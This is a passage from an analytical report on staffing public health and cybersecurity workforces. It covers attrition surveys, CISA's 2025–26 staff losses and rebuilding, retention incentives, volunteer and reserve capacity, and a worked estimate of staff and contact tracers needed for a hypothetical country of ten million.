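The de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* followed up in March 2026, after a year of federal cuts, and received 4,827 replies (a 36% response rate). One in four respondents, and 31% of those aged 35 and under, planned to leave within a year. Burnout had worsened for 35% of all respondents and 47% of the younger group.

About as many people planned to leave in 2026 as in late 2024, even though many felt more strained. One explanation is that the follow-up survey went only to people who had answered in 2024, and those who had since quit or lost their jobs probably didn't reply. The follow-up also missed everyone hired since 2024. If the sample was typical, only about 13% of the staff originally approached would have answered both times, so small changes between the surveys mean little.

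The follow-up also asked people who planned to leave what they would do next:

| Plan after leaving | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Another government job in public health | 27% | 20% |
| A public health job outside government | 14% | 15% |
| A government job in another field | 17% | 19% |
| A job outside government in another field | 19% | 23% |
| Retirement | 15% | 17% |
| Further education | 5% | 3% |

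In 2026, 35% of those planning to leave expected to stay in public health, down from 41%, while 59% expected to retire or work in a different field. A quarter of the workforce planned to leave, so that 59% is about 15% of all staff. For a national planner, 15% is a better starting point than 25%, but it still has to be adjusted for people who won't carry out their plans.

### How many actually left

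The best check on stated plans to leave is a study that compared staff's answers to the 2017 survey with who was still there in 2021. McDill (2023), in *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees*, reports that 46% of about 150,000 employees had left by then. If they left at a constant rate, that is about 14% a year, roughly half the share who said in later surveys that they might leave.

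Halving every survey figure would be a mistake, however. Among employees aged 35 and under, 74% had left within the four years, or about 29% a year, which is close to the 31% of young staff who planned to leave in 2026. The two figures come from different periods, one of which included a pandemic, but they suggest that planners should take young workers' stated plans more seriously than older workers'.

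Recent recruits left even faster. Of those who had been at their agency for five years or less in 2017, 77% had left by 2021, or about 31% a year. The study omits anyone who joined after the 2017 survey and left before the 2021 one, so the true attrition rate was probably higher than 14%. A department that has just hired many people should expect to lose a larger share of its staff than usual for several years.

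The researchers warned that 129,000 people, or 57% of the workforce, could leave by 2025 if the trend continued. That figure does not account for new hires, and local departments had grown by 2022, largely by hiring contract workers with COVID-19 money.

Good national figures on what happened to those workers when the money ended are hard to find. Some lost their jobs abruptly, as in Dallas County in 2025. An ordinary attrition rate does not predict such losses. At 14% attrition, a department with 60 permanent and 40 grant-funded staff would expect to keep 86 of them. If the grant ended that year and nobody moved to a permanent post, it would keep about 52. Planners should therefore count grant-funded staff separately and record when each grant ends.

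### Cybersecurity staff

In the ISC2 (2025) survey, 68% of cybersecurity workers were satisfied with their jobs. Three quarters said they were likely to stay with their employer for the next year, and 66% for the next two. The remaining quarter presumably includes people who were unsure, so it is not an estimate of how many will leave.

Respondents were more attached to the field than to their employers, and 78% planned to stay in cybersecurity for the rest of their careers. Even if all the others left, they would do so over many years, so annual exits from the field would be far below 25%. But 28% had considered changing careers because of the job market, and people who had already left the field are unlikely to have answered the survey.

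A weak job market can also make retention look better than it is. Many employers had frozen hiring in 2025, so some dissatisfied people may have stayed because they couldn't find another job. ISC2 expects retention may become harder when the market improves.

Data on actual turnover are much rarer than survey data. Hysen (2024), testifying to Congress for the Department of Homeland Security, said that a special personnel system for the department's cyber staff had kept 94% of them over two years, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. Those figures correspond to annual attrition of about 3% and 11%. With the same number of hires each year, the lower attrition rate would sustain a workforce more than three times as large.

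This is encouraging, but the system was new, and Hysen acknowledged the need for data over a longer period. More than half of its employees were in entry-level or developmental roles and may have had less reason to leave than experienced engineers, whom private firms compete for. The department had also hired fewer people than planned, so the result may not hold for a larger, less carefully chosen group.

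### CISA's losses and rebuilding

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 had left or been removed from active service by the middle of that year, according to a letter to Congress's auditors from the Office of Democratic Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026). Some lost their jobs, some resigned and others moved to different agencies. Mark Montgomery, who directs a cyber policy group, said in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025) that people had left "randomly from different jobs" and that the agency had lost a disproportionate number of senior executives.

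CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, defended the cuts at a House hearing in January 2026, saying "we have the staff that we need", according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. He argued that the agency should measure its capability by outcomes rather than headcount, and said it had dropped work outside its core mission. He also said it had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025.

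Totals for a single year can't show whether CISA did more or less than before, or how much of the work it did before the departures. Judging an agency by its results is reasonable, and an agency that drops some of its work may well need fewer people. But when a committee member asked whether CISA had analysed its staffing needs, Gottumukkala repeated that the agency didn't measure capability by headcount.

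He also gave CISA's attrition in 2025 as about 7.5%, compared with 9.25% across the government. The 7.5% cannot include everyone who left. CISA had 2,389 employees in December 2025, according to MeriTalk, so its headcount had fallen by about 28% in a year. The attrition figure probably leaves out layoffs, transfers and buyouts. Agencies' attrition rates are comparable only if they count the same kinds of departure.

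State officials and industry leaders told a senator that they had experienced "reduced responsiveness and support" from CISA, according to The Record's *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*. The person behind much of CISA's work to warn organisations about ransomware had also left. These accounts come mostly from opponents of the cuts and people who want CISA's help, and they don't measure how much slower the agency became.

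CISA's own hiring plans are stronger evidence that it had lost people it needed. In March 2026, two months after the hearing, its new acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire more than 300 people. In June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said the agency needed about 600, according to The Record's *DHS chief says president has met with likely CISA nominee*. He thought the hiring would probably take a year after a permanent director was in place, and he did not intend to restore every lost post.

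Even 600 recruits would not return CISA to its former size. By August it had about 2,200 employees, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). If 9.25% of them left in a year, about 200 recruits would only replace leavers. CISA would end the year with about 2,600 people if it hired 600, or about 2,330 if it hired 329, the target it was working towards in June. Mullin also described the agency as "about half-staffed", which would mean it needed about 4,400 people, far more than it had before the cuts.

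Recruitment has been slow too. In September about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). When senators questioned Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, on 19 November, he offered to analyse the agency's gaps and ask for more resources if it needed them, but made no commitment on staffing (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). Two senators planned to hold up his confirmation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). If the Senate hasn't confirmed him by 3 January 2027, the president will have to nominate him again.

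The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, by contrast, would eliminate about 870 CISA posts. A House bill would give the agency about $400 million more than the White House requested, including $31 million for critical hires. A security engineer with an offer from CISA would have good reason to wonder whether the job would last. Walkinshaw thought restaffing would be "a very difficult thing to do" because cyber staff had watched the agency push out their colleagues.

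In August, Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the effects of the cuts. GAO replied that it was still deciding whether to do so, and it does not appear to have published a review by early December. Many former CISA staff may now be defending private companies, in which case the country has lost less capacity than the agency has, but it is hard to say how many without a review that tracks where they went.

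### Pay and bonuses

Better pay is the obvious way to keep people whom private firms want, and 31% of ISC2's respondents named insufficient pay as a cause of dissatisfaction. Pay may have contributed to the low attrition that Hysen described, because the department designed its system to compete with private employers. But the system also changed how the department hired and promoted people, which may have helped too.

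CISA's bonus scheme could have provided better evidence. It paid some employees an extra 10% of salary for their job duties and others 20 to 25% for unusual skills, according to MeriTalk. It cost more than $138 million over about four years. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA had paid ineligible staff and had not documented who received the money. At least 240 of the ineligible recipients worked in mission support and got $21,000 to $25,000 a year each, according to FEDmanager's *Money Meant to Retain Top Cyber Talent Was Misused by CISA*. At the midpoint of that range, their bonuses totaled about $5.5 million a year.

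Without reliable records, nobody can compare departure rates between staff who received the bonus and similar staff who didn't. The administration ended the scheme in December 2025, when it covered nearly half of CISA's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). The misuse was a good reason to reform the scheme. Ending it during a staffing crisis was riskier than reforming it, although there is no proof that the bonuses had been persuading people to stay.

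A planner can calculate how many departures a bonus would have to prevent to pay for itself. *Determinants of workplace perceptions among federal, state, and local public health staff* cites estimates that replacing someone in the private sector costs 50 to 200% of a year's salary. An agency with 1,000 staff on $100,000 each would spend $10 million a year on a 10% bonus for all of them. At the highest replacement cost, $200,000, the bonus would have to prevent 50 departures a year to break even. If 150 people normally leave each year, attrition would have to fall by a third, which is a lot to expect when most of the money goes to people who would have stayed anyway.

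The bonus makes more financial sense for a small group that is hard to keep. If 100 specialists have 25% attrition, giving only them the same bonus costs $1 million and has to prevent five of the usual 25 departures to break even. Specialists may also cost more than average to replace. The agency could test whether the bonus reduces departures by starting it a year earlier in randomly chosen teams and comparing how many people leave those teams and the others.

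### Service obligations

A service obligation requires someone to stay for a fixed time in return for training, as CyberCorps does with its scholarships. It can enlarge a workforce even if many people leave when it ends. In the example with 600 recruits a year and 25% attrition, a three-year obligation that everyone honoured would raise the steady-state workforce from 2,400 to about 3,600. If half of the recruits left when the obligation ended, it would still be about 3,000.

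Those figures assume the obligation doesn't put off good candidates, but it might, particularly if they could end up in debt because the government stopped hiring. An obligation also does little to retain people with ten years' experience, unless the employer offers them further training in exchange for a few more years of service.

### Workload, careers and job security

Burnout is a plausible reason for staff to leave, but most of the evidence concerns plans to leave rather than actual departures. *Burnout, Belonging, and Mental Well-Being* (McCall, Perkins and Alford, 2026) used the 2024 PH WINS survey to study local health department staff and found that burnout, a sense of belonging at the agency, and mental and emotional well-being were each associated with intent to leave. The survey asked about all of these at the same time, so it can't show which came first. For example, someone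 who has already decided to leave may then feel less attached to the agency.

Still, overwork and attrition probably reinforce each other. If two of a team's ten investigators leave and the caseload stays the same, each of the other eight has 25% more work. In ISC2's survey of cybersecurity workers, 32% said staff and skills shortages left them overworked. A manager who can borrow staff or drop less important work for a few months may prevent further departures at little cost.

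Career prospects matter about as much in both fields. The same share of cyber workers, 32%, complained of too few chances to advance, and 42% of the public health staff who planned to leave in 2026 gave this as a top reason. Small organisations have few senior posts. They could create a higher grade for technical experts who don't want to manage people, or share a career path with neighbouring departments so that investigators could move up without leaving public health.

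Flexible working may be cheaper still. About 75% of cyber workers who had the working arrangement they preferred were satisfied with their jobs, compared with only 43% of those who were in the office full time but wanted to be fully remote. Some of that difference may reflect employers who are inflexible in other ways too. Remote work is impossible for a laboratory technician and difficult for an analyst who handles classified material.

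Governments have often competed for staff by offering secure jobs and good benefits rather than high pay. In the 2026 follow-up, 79% of public health workers named benefits as a top reason to stay, up from 70% in 2024. But among those planning to leave, the share who gave job instability as a top reason rose from 11% to 22%. A department that can't match private salaries could still give its best temporary investigators permanent posts before their grants run out, or tell them a year before then whether it will.

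No one can yet rank these measures by how many departures they prevent per dollar spent. In 2025, GAO found that the White House's national cyber workforce strategy did not call for evaluating how effective individual initiatives were. Employers could start with their own payroll records, which show who left, when, and after how long. If most departures come in the second year, for example, a pay rise or promotion after 18 months would probably keep more people than a signing bonus.

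## Reserves, volunteers and shared teams

Even a country that keeps most of its staff may suddenly need more defenders than it can hire and train in time. It can reassign public employees, call up reservists or volunteers, hire contractors, or borrow staff from less busy regions. It can also have one team serve many small organisations. But most of the people it would call on already have jobs, often in the same hospitals and security teams that the emergency would strain, so a reserve usually supplies far fewer people than it has members.

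### How many reservists would arrive

Suppose a country has 1,000 health reservists (all figures here are illustrative). In a national epidemic, 60% of them are needed in their ordinary jobs, for example as hospital nurses, which leaves 400 available. If 70% of those 400 answer the call, 280 arrive. At these rates, the country would need about 3,570 reservists for 1,000 to arrive.

The number depends heavily on the kind of emergency:

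| Share with essential duties | 50% of the rest answer | 70% answer | 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 560 | 720 |
| 60% | 200 | 280 | 360 |
| 80% | 100 | 140 | 180 |

The top row might fit a flood in one region, when hospitals elsewhere can spare some nurses. The bottom row might fit a cyberattack on the whole country, because most cyber reservists would have their own employers' networks to defend.

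Ordering the other 600 reservists to report wouldn't help much. A nurse who moves from one hospital to another adds nothing to the national total, though the move makes sense if the second hospital is in much worse trouble.

Some people also belong to more than one reserve. If a country has 1,000 medical volunteers and 500 military reservists, and 200 people are both, it has 1,300 people in reserve rather than 1,500. Part-time service reduces capacity further. If each of the 280 people who arrive can give one day a week, they do the work of 56 people working five days.

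A government could replace these percentages with measured ones fairly cheaply by asking reservists what their employers would expect of them in each kind of emergency, then phoning a random sample one evening to ask who could report the next morning.

### Health reserves

The times in this table are rough judgements.

| Extra staff | How soon | Suitable tasks | Who pays and bears liability | Already needed in their jobs |
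|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassigned public employees | Days | Contact tracing, phone lines, data entry | Usual employer | Many, unless their offices have closed |
| Medical Reserve Corps | Hours to days | Vaccination, testing, shelters | Local units and grants; legal protection varies | Many nurses and doctors, fewer retired people |
| National Guard | Days | Transport, security, setting up sites | State or federal government | Members who work in hospitals or the police |
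| Contract and foundation staff | Weeks to months | Contact tracing, some specialist work | Health department or grant; the contract should settle liability | Few, if they were out of work |
| Staff from other regions | Days | Specialist work | Usually the region that asks for help | Nearly all |

The planning office of the US health department (ASPE, 2023) did the broadest evaluation of these methods, reviewing published studies and interviewing 27 officials and experts about COVID-19. The interviews show what officials found useful, but not how many infections or deaths each method prevented.

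Every health agency interviewed had reassigned some of its own staff. This was quick, but assignments meant to last a few weeks often lasted months or years, which added to burnout and left other programmes short of people. Grant rules also limited reassignment. One agency could not reassign its diabetes prevention staff even though the pandemic had closed the places where they worked. Another could not use its COVID-19 recruits to investigate a hepatitis outbreak. Governments could avoid both restrictions by writing an emergency exception into grants beforehand.

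The Medical Reserve Corps is a national network of local volunteer units, most of them attached to health departments. In NACCHO's *2022 MRC Network Profile*, 486 units reported about 276,600 volunteers, of whom 17% were nurses and a third had no medical or public health background. Units recorded about 1.1 million volunteer hours that year, an average of four per volunteer and equivalent to about 650 full-time staff. ASPR, the federal office that runs the corps, reported almost 300,000 hours for 2025 in *Training, Preparing, Responding* (2026), equivalent to about 175 full-time staff.

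An emergency reserve needn't work many hours in a quiet year. After a shooting at Brown University, for example, more than 30 volunteers deployed at short notice and helped set up a centre where families could reunite. But 2022 was not a quiet year, so planners should not count 276,600 volunteers as anything close to that many extra workers.

The membership figures are also unreliable. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025) found that 41% of units had reported the same number of volunteers every year from 2020 to 2023, but unit leaders told the auditors that membership had risen sharply and then fallen. One Illinois unit grew from 200 volunteers to about 2,000 during the pandemic and then shrank to about 220.

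Most units helped at testing or vaccination clinics, while only 7% developed the capacity to reinforce hospitals. About a quarter of volunteers were 66 or older. Retired nurses are less likely to be needed elsewhere, but a respiratory disease puts them at greater risk. Units named exposure to risk as the main barrier to their COVID-19 work. About four in ten units did not record whether their volunteers were employed or retired, so they couldn't tell how many would be available. In 2020, Hawaii had trouble filling some requests for hurricane help because volunteers were already working on COVID-19.

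Volunteers cost less than employees, but they still cost money. The units that answered NACCHO's survey received $21.5 million in 2022, or about $19 for each hour of volunteering, though some of that money paid for future readiness. About 30% of units had no legal protection for volunteers beyond federal law, or did not know whether they had any, so a nurse might reasonably worry about who would pay if a patient sued.

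The National Guard, the part-time military force that each state can call up, had about 40,000 members working on COVID-19 at the peak. ASPE's interviewees valued them for transporting samples, directing traffic and setting up vaccination sites. Some Guard members had trouble recording patients' data accurately, and some health agencies worried that uniforms would frighten refugees and undocumented immigrants. Agencies also didn't know how long the Guard would stay, which made it hard to plan for its departure.

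Using contractors was often the quickest way to get many contact tracers. In interviews with ten US health agencies for *Case Investigation and Contact Tracing*, all four that had reached 30 tracers per 100,000 people had combined their own staff with contractors. Managers said the contract workforce "roller coastered" with case numbers, and they often didn't know how many contractors were available. One agency that hired its own staff went from none to 120 between January and August 2020, so direct hiring can also be fairly fast when money is available.

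Specialists took longer to hire. The CDC Foundation placed 773 people in the first phase of its COVID-19 hiring, according to the foundation's *Filling the Gaps*, and eventually filled about 4,000 posts. A larger, federally funded round began in mid-2021, and by January 2022 the foundation had hired about 2,300 people. Health agencies praised the recruits, but most went to states and big cities, and some permanent staff resented the foundation's higher pay.

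Route Fifty's *Thousands of Experts Hired to Aid Public Health Departments* (2022) reports that the foundation spent almost $289 million on the 4,000 recruits, or about $72,000 each. The foundation expected at most about 800 to stay with the departments where it had placed them.

Hiring people who are out of work avoids most of the double counting. Baltimore recruited 275 people for its Health Corps, and more than 85% had been unemployed, furloughed or underemployed, according to the Annie E. Casey Foundation's *Baltimore Health Corps Hires 275 Staffers*. The foundation helped pay for the programme, but these figures don't depend on its opinion of the results. An attack that caused no lockdown would leave fewer people looking for work.

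Borrowing staff from other regions works best when an emergency is local. The CDC sent more than 700 employees to 55 health agencies in the first six months of the pandemic, and some agencies wanted more staff than it could supply. US states have a mutual aid agreement that recognises visiting medical staff's licences, but interviewees wanted better arrangements for vetting, housing and insuring volunteers who cross state lines.

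### Cyber reserves

Cyber reserves are much smaller, and there is less evidence of what they have achieved. The times here are again judgements.

| Extra staff | How soon | Suitable tasks | Who pays and bears liability | Already needed in their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Days | Response to major incidents | EU budget; contracts should settle liability | Most, because providers have other clients |
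| Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit | Hours to days | Response, exercises, advice | Mainly the state | Most |
| US state volunteer corps | Hours to days | Early response, security checks | State; legal protection varies | Most |
| National Guard cyber teams | Days | Response and recovery | State or federal government | Many, because part-time members often work in IT |
| University clinics | Weeks to months | Security checks, plans, training | Universities and donors; an agreement with the client | Few students, but most supervisors |

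The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of private security companies that have agreed to help after major incidents. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, national cyber authorities, EU institutions and some countries outside the EU can request help. A hospital would normally have to go through its national authority. Companies must pass a check on who controls them to join. If countries don't need the reserved time for an emergency, they can use it for exercises and other preparation, so less money is wasted.

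The budget is €36 million over three years, according to MLex's *Enisa takes charge of EU Cybersecurity Reserve, receives EUR36 million funding* (2025). If an expert costs €1,200 a day, an illustrative figure, €12 million a year buys 10,000 days, or about 47 full-time staff. That could make a real difference to one country in trouble, but not to all 27 member states at once. The companies may also have promised the same experts to banks and hospitals that pay them directly. ENISA could ask each company how many people it would still have for the reserve if all its largest clients asked for help on the same day.

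Estonia's Cyber Defence Unit, part of a volunteer military organisation called the Defence League, was founded in 2011 in response to the cyberattacks of 2007. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by Microsoft, attributes public enthusiasm for the league to the threat from Russia. It also notes that the cyber unit gives members practice that helps their careers. A country without such a threat might find it harder to attract volunteers, though it could still offer training.

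The unit's size is hard to establish. According to a 2013 study by NATO CCDCOE, the alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the league did not publish a separate figure for the unit. The league has about 18,000 members, but few of them are cyber specialists. There also seems to be little public information about how the unit has performed in real incidents.

Estonia also has a state cyber reserve for incidents that severely disrupt a critical service. RIA, the government's information system authority, says the reserve draws on its own experts, other state IT agencies and the volunteer unit. Adding up the headcounts of the reserve, the agencies and the volunteer unit would therefore count some people twice. Military service is another source of skilled people, as some conscripts take an 11-week cyber course followed by an 18-week internship.

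In the United States, Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* lists six states with active volunteer corps. New Jersey announced another in December 2025. Its unpaid volunteers must go through screening and training, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Joins States Creating Volunteer Cybersecurity Corps* (2025).

Michigan's corps, founded in 2013, was the first. It had 99 members when Corp! Magazine reported that it had responded to three attacks on local governments in 2019. If each response took ten volunteers five days, the total would be 150 person-days, less than one full-time employee works in a year. The corps's manager cited confidentiality in declining to say whether the volunteers had succeeded. That concern is understandable, but states could still publish anonymous figures on how quickly volunteers arrived and how long recovery took.

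Volunteers' usefulness depends partly on the rules for calling them out. Ohio's reserve has about 50 members and needs the governor's approval to mobilise, according to Route Fifty's *How volunteers help states shore up cybersecurity* (2022). In Wisconsin, victims can contact the volunteer team and their insurer at the same time. The volunteers can then start work while the insurer's experts are still travelling (GCN, 2022). Other states could copy Wisconsin's arrangement at very little cost.

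National Guard cyber teams can take on larger incidents. In July 2025, Minnesota's governor sent Guard specialists to help Saint Paul four days after the city detected an attack. That is quick for a government, but by then much of the work is likely to be recovery.

University clinics are better suited to prevention. Students, supervised by teachers or professionals, typically check a small organisation's security and help it write a response plan. Good figures on whether the clinics' clients suffer fewer successful attacks are hard to find. Clinics also follow the academic calendar, so they may have nobody available to help a town attacked in August.

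### One team for many organisations

Shared teams can help every day as well as in emergencies. Many small organisations already pay a company to manage their security, and ISACA, a professional association that sells cybersecurity certificates, recommends this for those that can't afford advanced AI tools. A public body could do the same for schools, clinics and small towns. Unlike most reserves, the team would already know its clients' networks and have permission to work on them. It would also need far fewer people than if each client ran its own round-the-clock team.

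One of the main risks of sharing a response team is that it may be too small if many clients need it at once. Suppose a provider has ten response teams and 200 clients. If attacks are unrelated and only three clients usually need help in the same week, it has plenty of capacity. But if a flaw in common software lets intruders into 60 clients' networks at the same time, 50 will have to wait. Clients should ask how the provider would decide whom to help first.

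Attackers can also reach clients through the provider. In 2021 criminals exploited Kaseya software that such providers use to manage clients' computers, and reached as many as 1,500 businesses. For most small organisations a competent provider is probably still safer than having no security staff, but a government should check the security of any provider that serves hundreds of hospitals.

### Why a cyber surge is harder

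A contact tracer can use much the same script for every patient, and San Francisco's first recruits began making calls after three hours of training. Computer networks differ much more than these interviews do, so before incident responders can do much, they need to know which machines matter, how they connect and what will stop working if someone switches one off. The staff who can explain this are usually the organization's busiest.

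Responders may also need administrator passwords, and victims have good reason to hesitate before giving them to a stranger, because a dishonest or careless helper could do as much damage as the intruder. Contact tracers also handle private information, but their mistakes normally affect one household, while a responder who wipes the wrong server could destroy a hospital's only good backup.

AI gives defenders less time to respond. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that agencies in the United States, Switzerland, Italy and Germany have warned that familiar attacks now move faster. If an intruder can spread through a network in hours, reserves that arrive days later will mostly repair the damage, and the organisation's own staff or regular provider will have to contain the attack.

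An advantage of cyber reserves is that members can do much of the work remotely. The Estonian Defence League says that many members of its cyber unit live abroad and take part online. A government can also prepare access in advance. Suppose it takes two days to map an essential operator's network, sign a confidentiality agreement and set up emergency accounts that stay locked until needed. Doing this for 1,000 operators would take 2,000 working days, or about a year's work for nine full-time staff. They would need to update the maps regularly, but this seems a small burden compared with losing the first days of every response.

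Briefly trained people could still do a good deal of the work that doesn't require judgement about the attack:

- phone organisations that use a vulnerable product and ask whether they have installed the fix
- check staff members' identities in person and give them new passwords
- list the computers in each building and label those that need repair
- reinstall standard software on laptops, following a checklist
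- answer calls from the public and keep a record of decisions

These tasks can take up much of a recovery. Suppose a hospital has to reinstall 3,000 laptops, and each needs 45 minutes of someone's attention. Eight specialists working eight-hour days would need about 35 days. Forty helpers could finish in about seven, while the specialists investigated the attack and restored the servers. Library or office staff could learn to reinstall laptops in a day, although someone with more experience should check a sample of their work.

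AI agents may eventually provide some of the specialist capacity too. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reports that a US Army task force has "mapped out" a cyber protection team in which agents fill every role, including network analyst. Unlike reservists and volunteers, agents don't have other jobs to leave, and a government with enough computing power could run many copies. They would still need access to unfamiliar systems, and people to approve risky actions. Operators' agreements with human responders could also specify which systems an agent may inspect and which it may change.

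## A worked estimate for a country of ten million people

A hypothetical country of ten million people would need about 5,600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) for everyday public health work and about 1,600 to watch the networks of its essential services. In an epidemic it would also need about 3,000 contact tracers. These figures combine the earlier steps. Many of the inputs are US ratios used only as an illustration, so the figures are not targets for a real country.

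The table gives all the main inputs. Officials interviewed for the Public Health Accreditation Board wanted any staffing tool to show its assumptions, and one predicted "horrendous pushback" if it didn't.

| Input | Value | Source | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health staff now | 31 FTEs per 100,000 people | Public Health Accreditation Board | Estimated from US surveys before COVID-19 |
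| Public health staff needed | 56 FTEs per 100,000 | Public Health Accreditation Board | Estimated from departments' own judgements |
| New public health staff | 800 a year | None | Assumed |
| Attrition | 10%, 15% or 25% | US staff records and surveys | Assumed; measured rate about 14% |
| Tracers, lower figure | 30 per 100,000 | NACCHO | Expert judgement |
| Tracers, higher figure | 281 per 100,000 | George Washington University's calculator | Calculated from US cases |
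| Work per tracer | 0.4 FTE | Celentano and colleagues | Measured in one city |
| Staff hours per case | 6 to 25 | *Coronavirus Disease Contact Tracing Outcomes and Cost, Salt Lake County, Utah*; ECDC | Lower figure measured, higher one assumed |
| Productive hours | 33 a week | None | Assumed |
| Essential operators | 1,000, sharing 50 centres with four seats each | None | Assumed |
| Growth in cyber work | 3 times | None | Assumed |
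| AI productivity multiplier | 1.92 | Example in which AI does 60% of the work five times as fast | Assumed; trials suggest about 1.3 |

Very few of these inputs are direct measurements, and none comes from the country itself. A real planner should replace the US ratios first.

### Public health staff over three years

The ratios of 31 and 56 FTEs per 100,000 people come from dividing the US totals of 103,000 and 183,000 FTEs by a population of about 328 million. For a country of ten million, the unrounded ratios imply 3,140 FTEs now and a need for 5,580, a gap of 2,440.

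Dividing the gap by three gives about 810 hires a year, which makes 800 look almost enough. But that leaves nobody to replace staff who leave. With 800 hires a year, the workforce would grow as follows:

| Attrition | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Steady state | Yearly hires needed to reach 5,580 in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,140 | 3,630 | 4,060 | 4,460 | 8,000 | 1,210 |
| 15% | 3,140 | 3,470 | 3,750 | 3,990 | 5,330 | 1,420 |
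| 25% | 3,140 | 3,160 | 3,170 | 3,170 | 3,200 | 1,840 |

The country would not close the gap in time at any of the three attrition rates. At 10%, its workforce would reach 5,580 in the seventh year. At 15%, it would never reach that size, because the workforce would stop growing at about 5,330. At 25%, about 785 people would leave in the first year, and nearly all new hires would be needed to replace them.

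The 25% rate matches the share of US public health workers who said in a 2026 survey that they planned to leave within a year. Actual departures were lower, averaging about 14% a year between 2017 and 2021. That rate would give this country about 4,080 FTEs after three years. The 25% row is best read as a bad case, perhaps one in which grants are not renewed.

A single attrition rate may still be too optimistic for a workforce with so many newcomers, since recent recruits in the same US data left at about 31% a year. If existing staff left at 14% and new recruits at 31%, the country would have about 3,730 FTEs after three years. This estimate is slightly pessimistic because the 14% already includes some recent recruits, but a planner who expects to hire quickly should still use separate rates for the two groups.

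If 65 of every 100 graduates start work, as in the earlier hiring example, the country also needs about 1,230 graduates a year to hire 800 people. Supervision should be manageable nationally, because at the earlier rate of one trainee for every two experienced staff, 3,140 staff can supervise 1,570 trainees at once. But a rural department with four investigators could take only two trainees.

The headcount will also overstate what the workforce can do. At 15% attrition, fewer than half of the 3,990 people in year 3 would have been there at the start. The country would have 27% more staff, but 39% of the experienced people it began with would have left.

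### Contact tracers in an epidemic

At NACCHO's benchmark of 30 tracers per 100,000 people, the country would need 3,000 FTEs. At 281 per 100,000, the calculator's estimate for the United States in the winter of 2020–21, it would need 28,100. San Francisco got 0.4 FTE of work from each person it mobilised. At that ratio, the country would have to mobilise 7,500 people to get 3,000 FTEs, or about 70,000 to get 28,100.

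Past programmes give some idea of what is possible. The last column scales each one to ten million people.

| Place | People tracing contacts | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2020 | 70,538 | 2,100 |
| San Francisco, 2020 | 270 | 3,000 |
| New York City, at its peak | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Wuhan, early 2020 | 9,000 | 8,200 |

The US figure comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021), the New York figure from NYC Health + Hospitals' *Voices of Contact Tracers Supporting NYC in Its Greatest Time of Need*, and the Wuhan figure from Reid and colleagues.

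Finding 70,000 people is not realistic. That is about one resident in 140, and roughly as many tracers as the United States had with 33 times the population. When Texas, Florida and California each needed about 30,000 tracers in the summer of 2020, Watson told Michigan Public (2020) it was "unreasonable to expect that sort of workforce". Even Florida's 30,000 would have been only about half the rate of 281 tracers per 100,000 residents.

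The higher figure is also very sensitive to its assumptions. NPR got the 30,000 for Florida, or about 140 per 100,000, from the university's calculator by assuming that each case had ten contacts and that tracers reached 45% of them. The Fitzhugh Mullan Institute for Health Workforce Equity's *Contact tracing is a huge success* gives 291 per 100,000 from the same calculator, for the same state and summer. Rapidly changing case numbers may explain part of the difference.

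A workforce of 3,000 FTEs is ambitious but possible. New York exceeded the benchmark of 30 per 100,000, according to CIDRAP's *Two early US programs successfully traced COVID case contacts*. New York's programme cost about $600 million. At the same cost per resident, this country would spend about $720 million, though wages in most places are lower than in New York.

Hiring 3,000 full-time tracers would be easier than borrowing 7,500 people for two days a week. Each person needs about 20 hours of training however much they work afterwards, and managing 7,500 people is a large job. In *Case Investigation and Contact Tracing*, a few officials said they had enough tracers but too few people to run the programme. Even the agencies that had met the benchmark reported staff shortages.

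Health departments could supply some of the first tracers from their existing staff. US state and local departments employ about 200,000 full-time-equivalent staff, and nearly half of them work outside the basic services that Staffing Up counted. At the same ratio to population, this country would have about 2,900 staff outside those services. Some of them provide care that can't stop in an epidemic, but a fifth of the 2,900 would still make a team of about 580 while hiring got under way.

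Fewer than 3,000 tracers could still help. In *Modeling the effect of exposure notification and non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, 15 tracers per 100,000 people, or 1,500 for a country of ten million, were enough to change the course of the epidemic in all three Washington counties studied. The model optimistically assumed a one-day delay, and the benefit depended on how fast cases were already growing.

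### When to switch to other measures

The Johns Hopkins threshold for fully effective tracing is 10 new cases a day per 100,000 people, or 1,000 cases a day in this country. At that rate, a staff of 3,000 FTEs would have about 14 hours for each case, more than twice what Salt Lake County used but well below ECDC's 25 hours for a case with ten contacts.

Data from 56 US health departments provide a check on the estimate. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing Efforts from Health Departments* (Spencer, Chung and colleagues, 2021) compared investigators' caseloads over a month in the summer of 2020. Four departments interviewed more than 90% of their priority patients within 24 hours, and all had fewer than 30 cases per investigator. Another four had more than 130 cases per investigator and completed fewer than 30% of interviews within 24 hours. Departments with high caseloads also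 learned of fewer contacts per patient.

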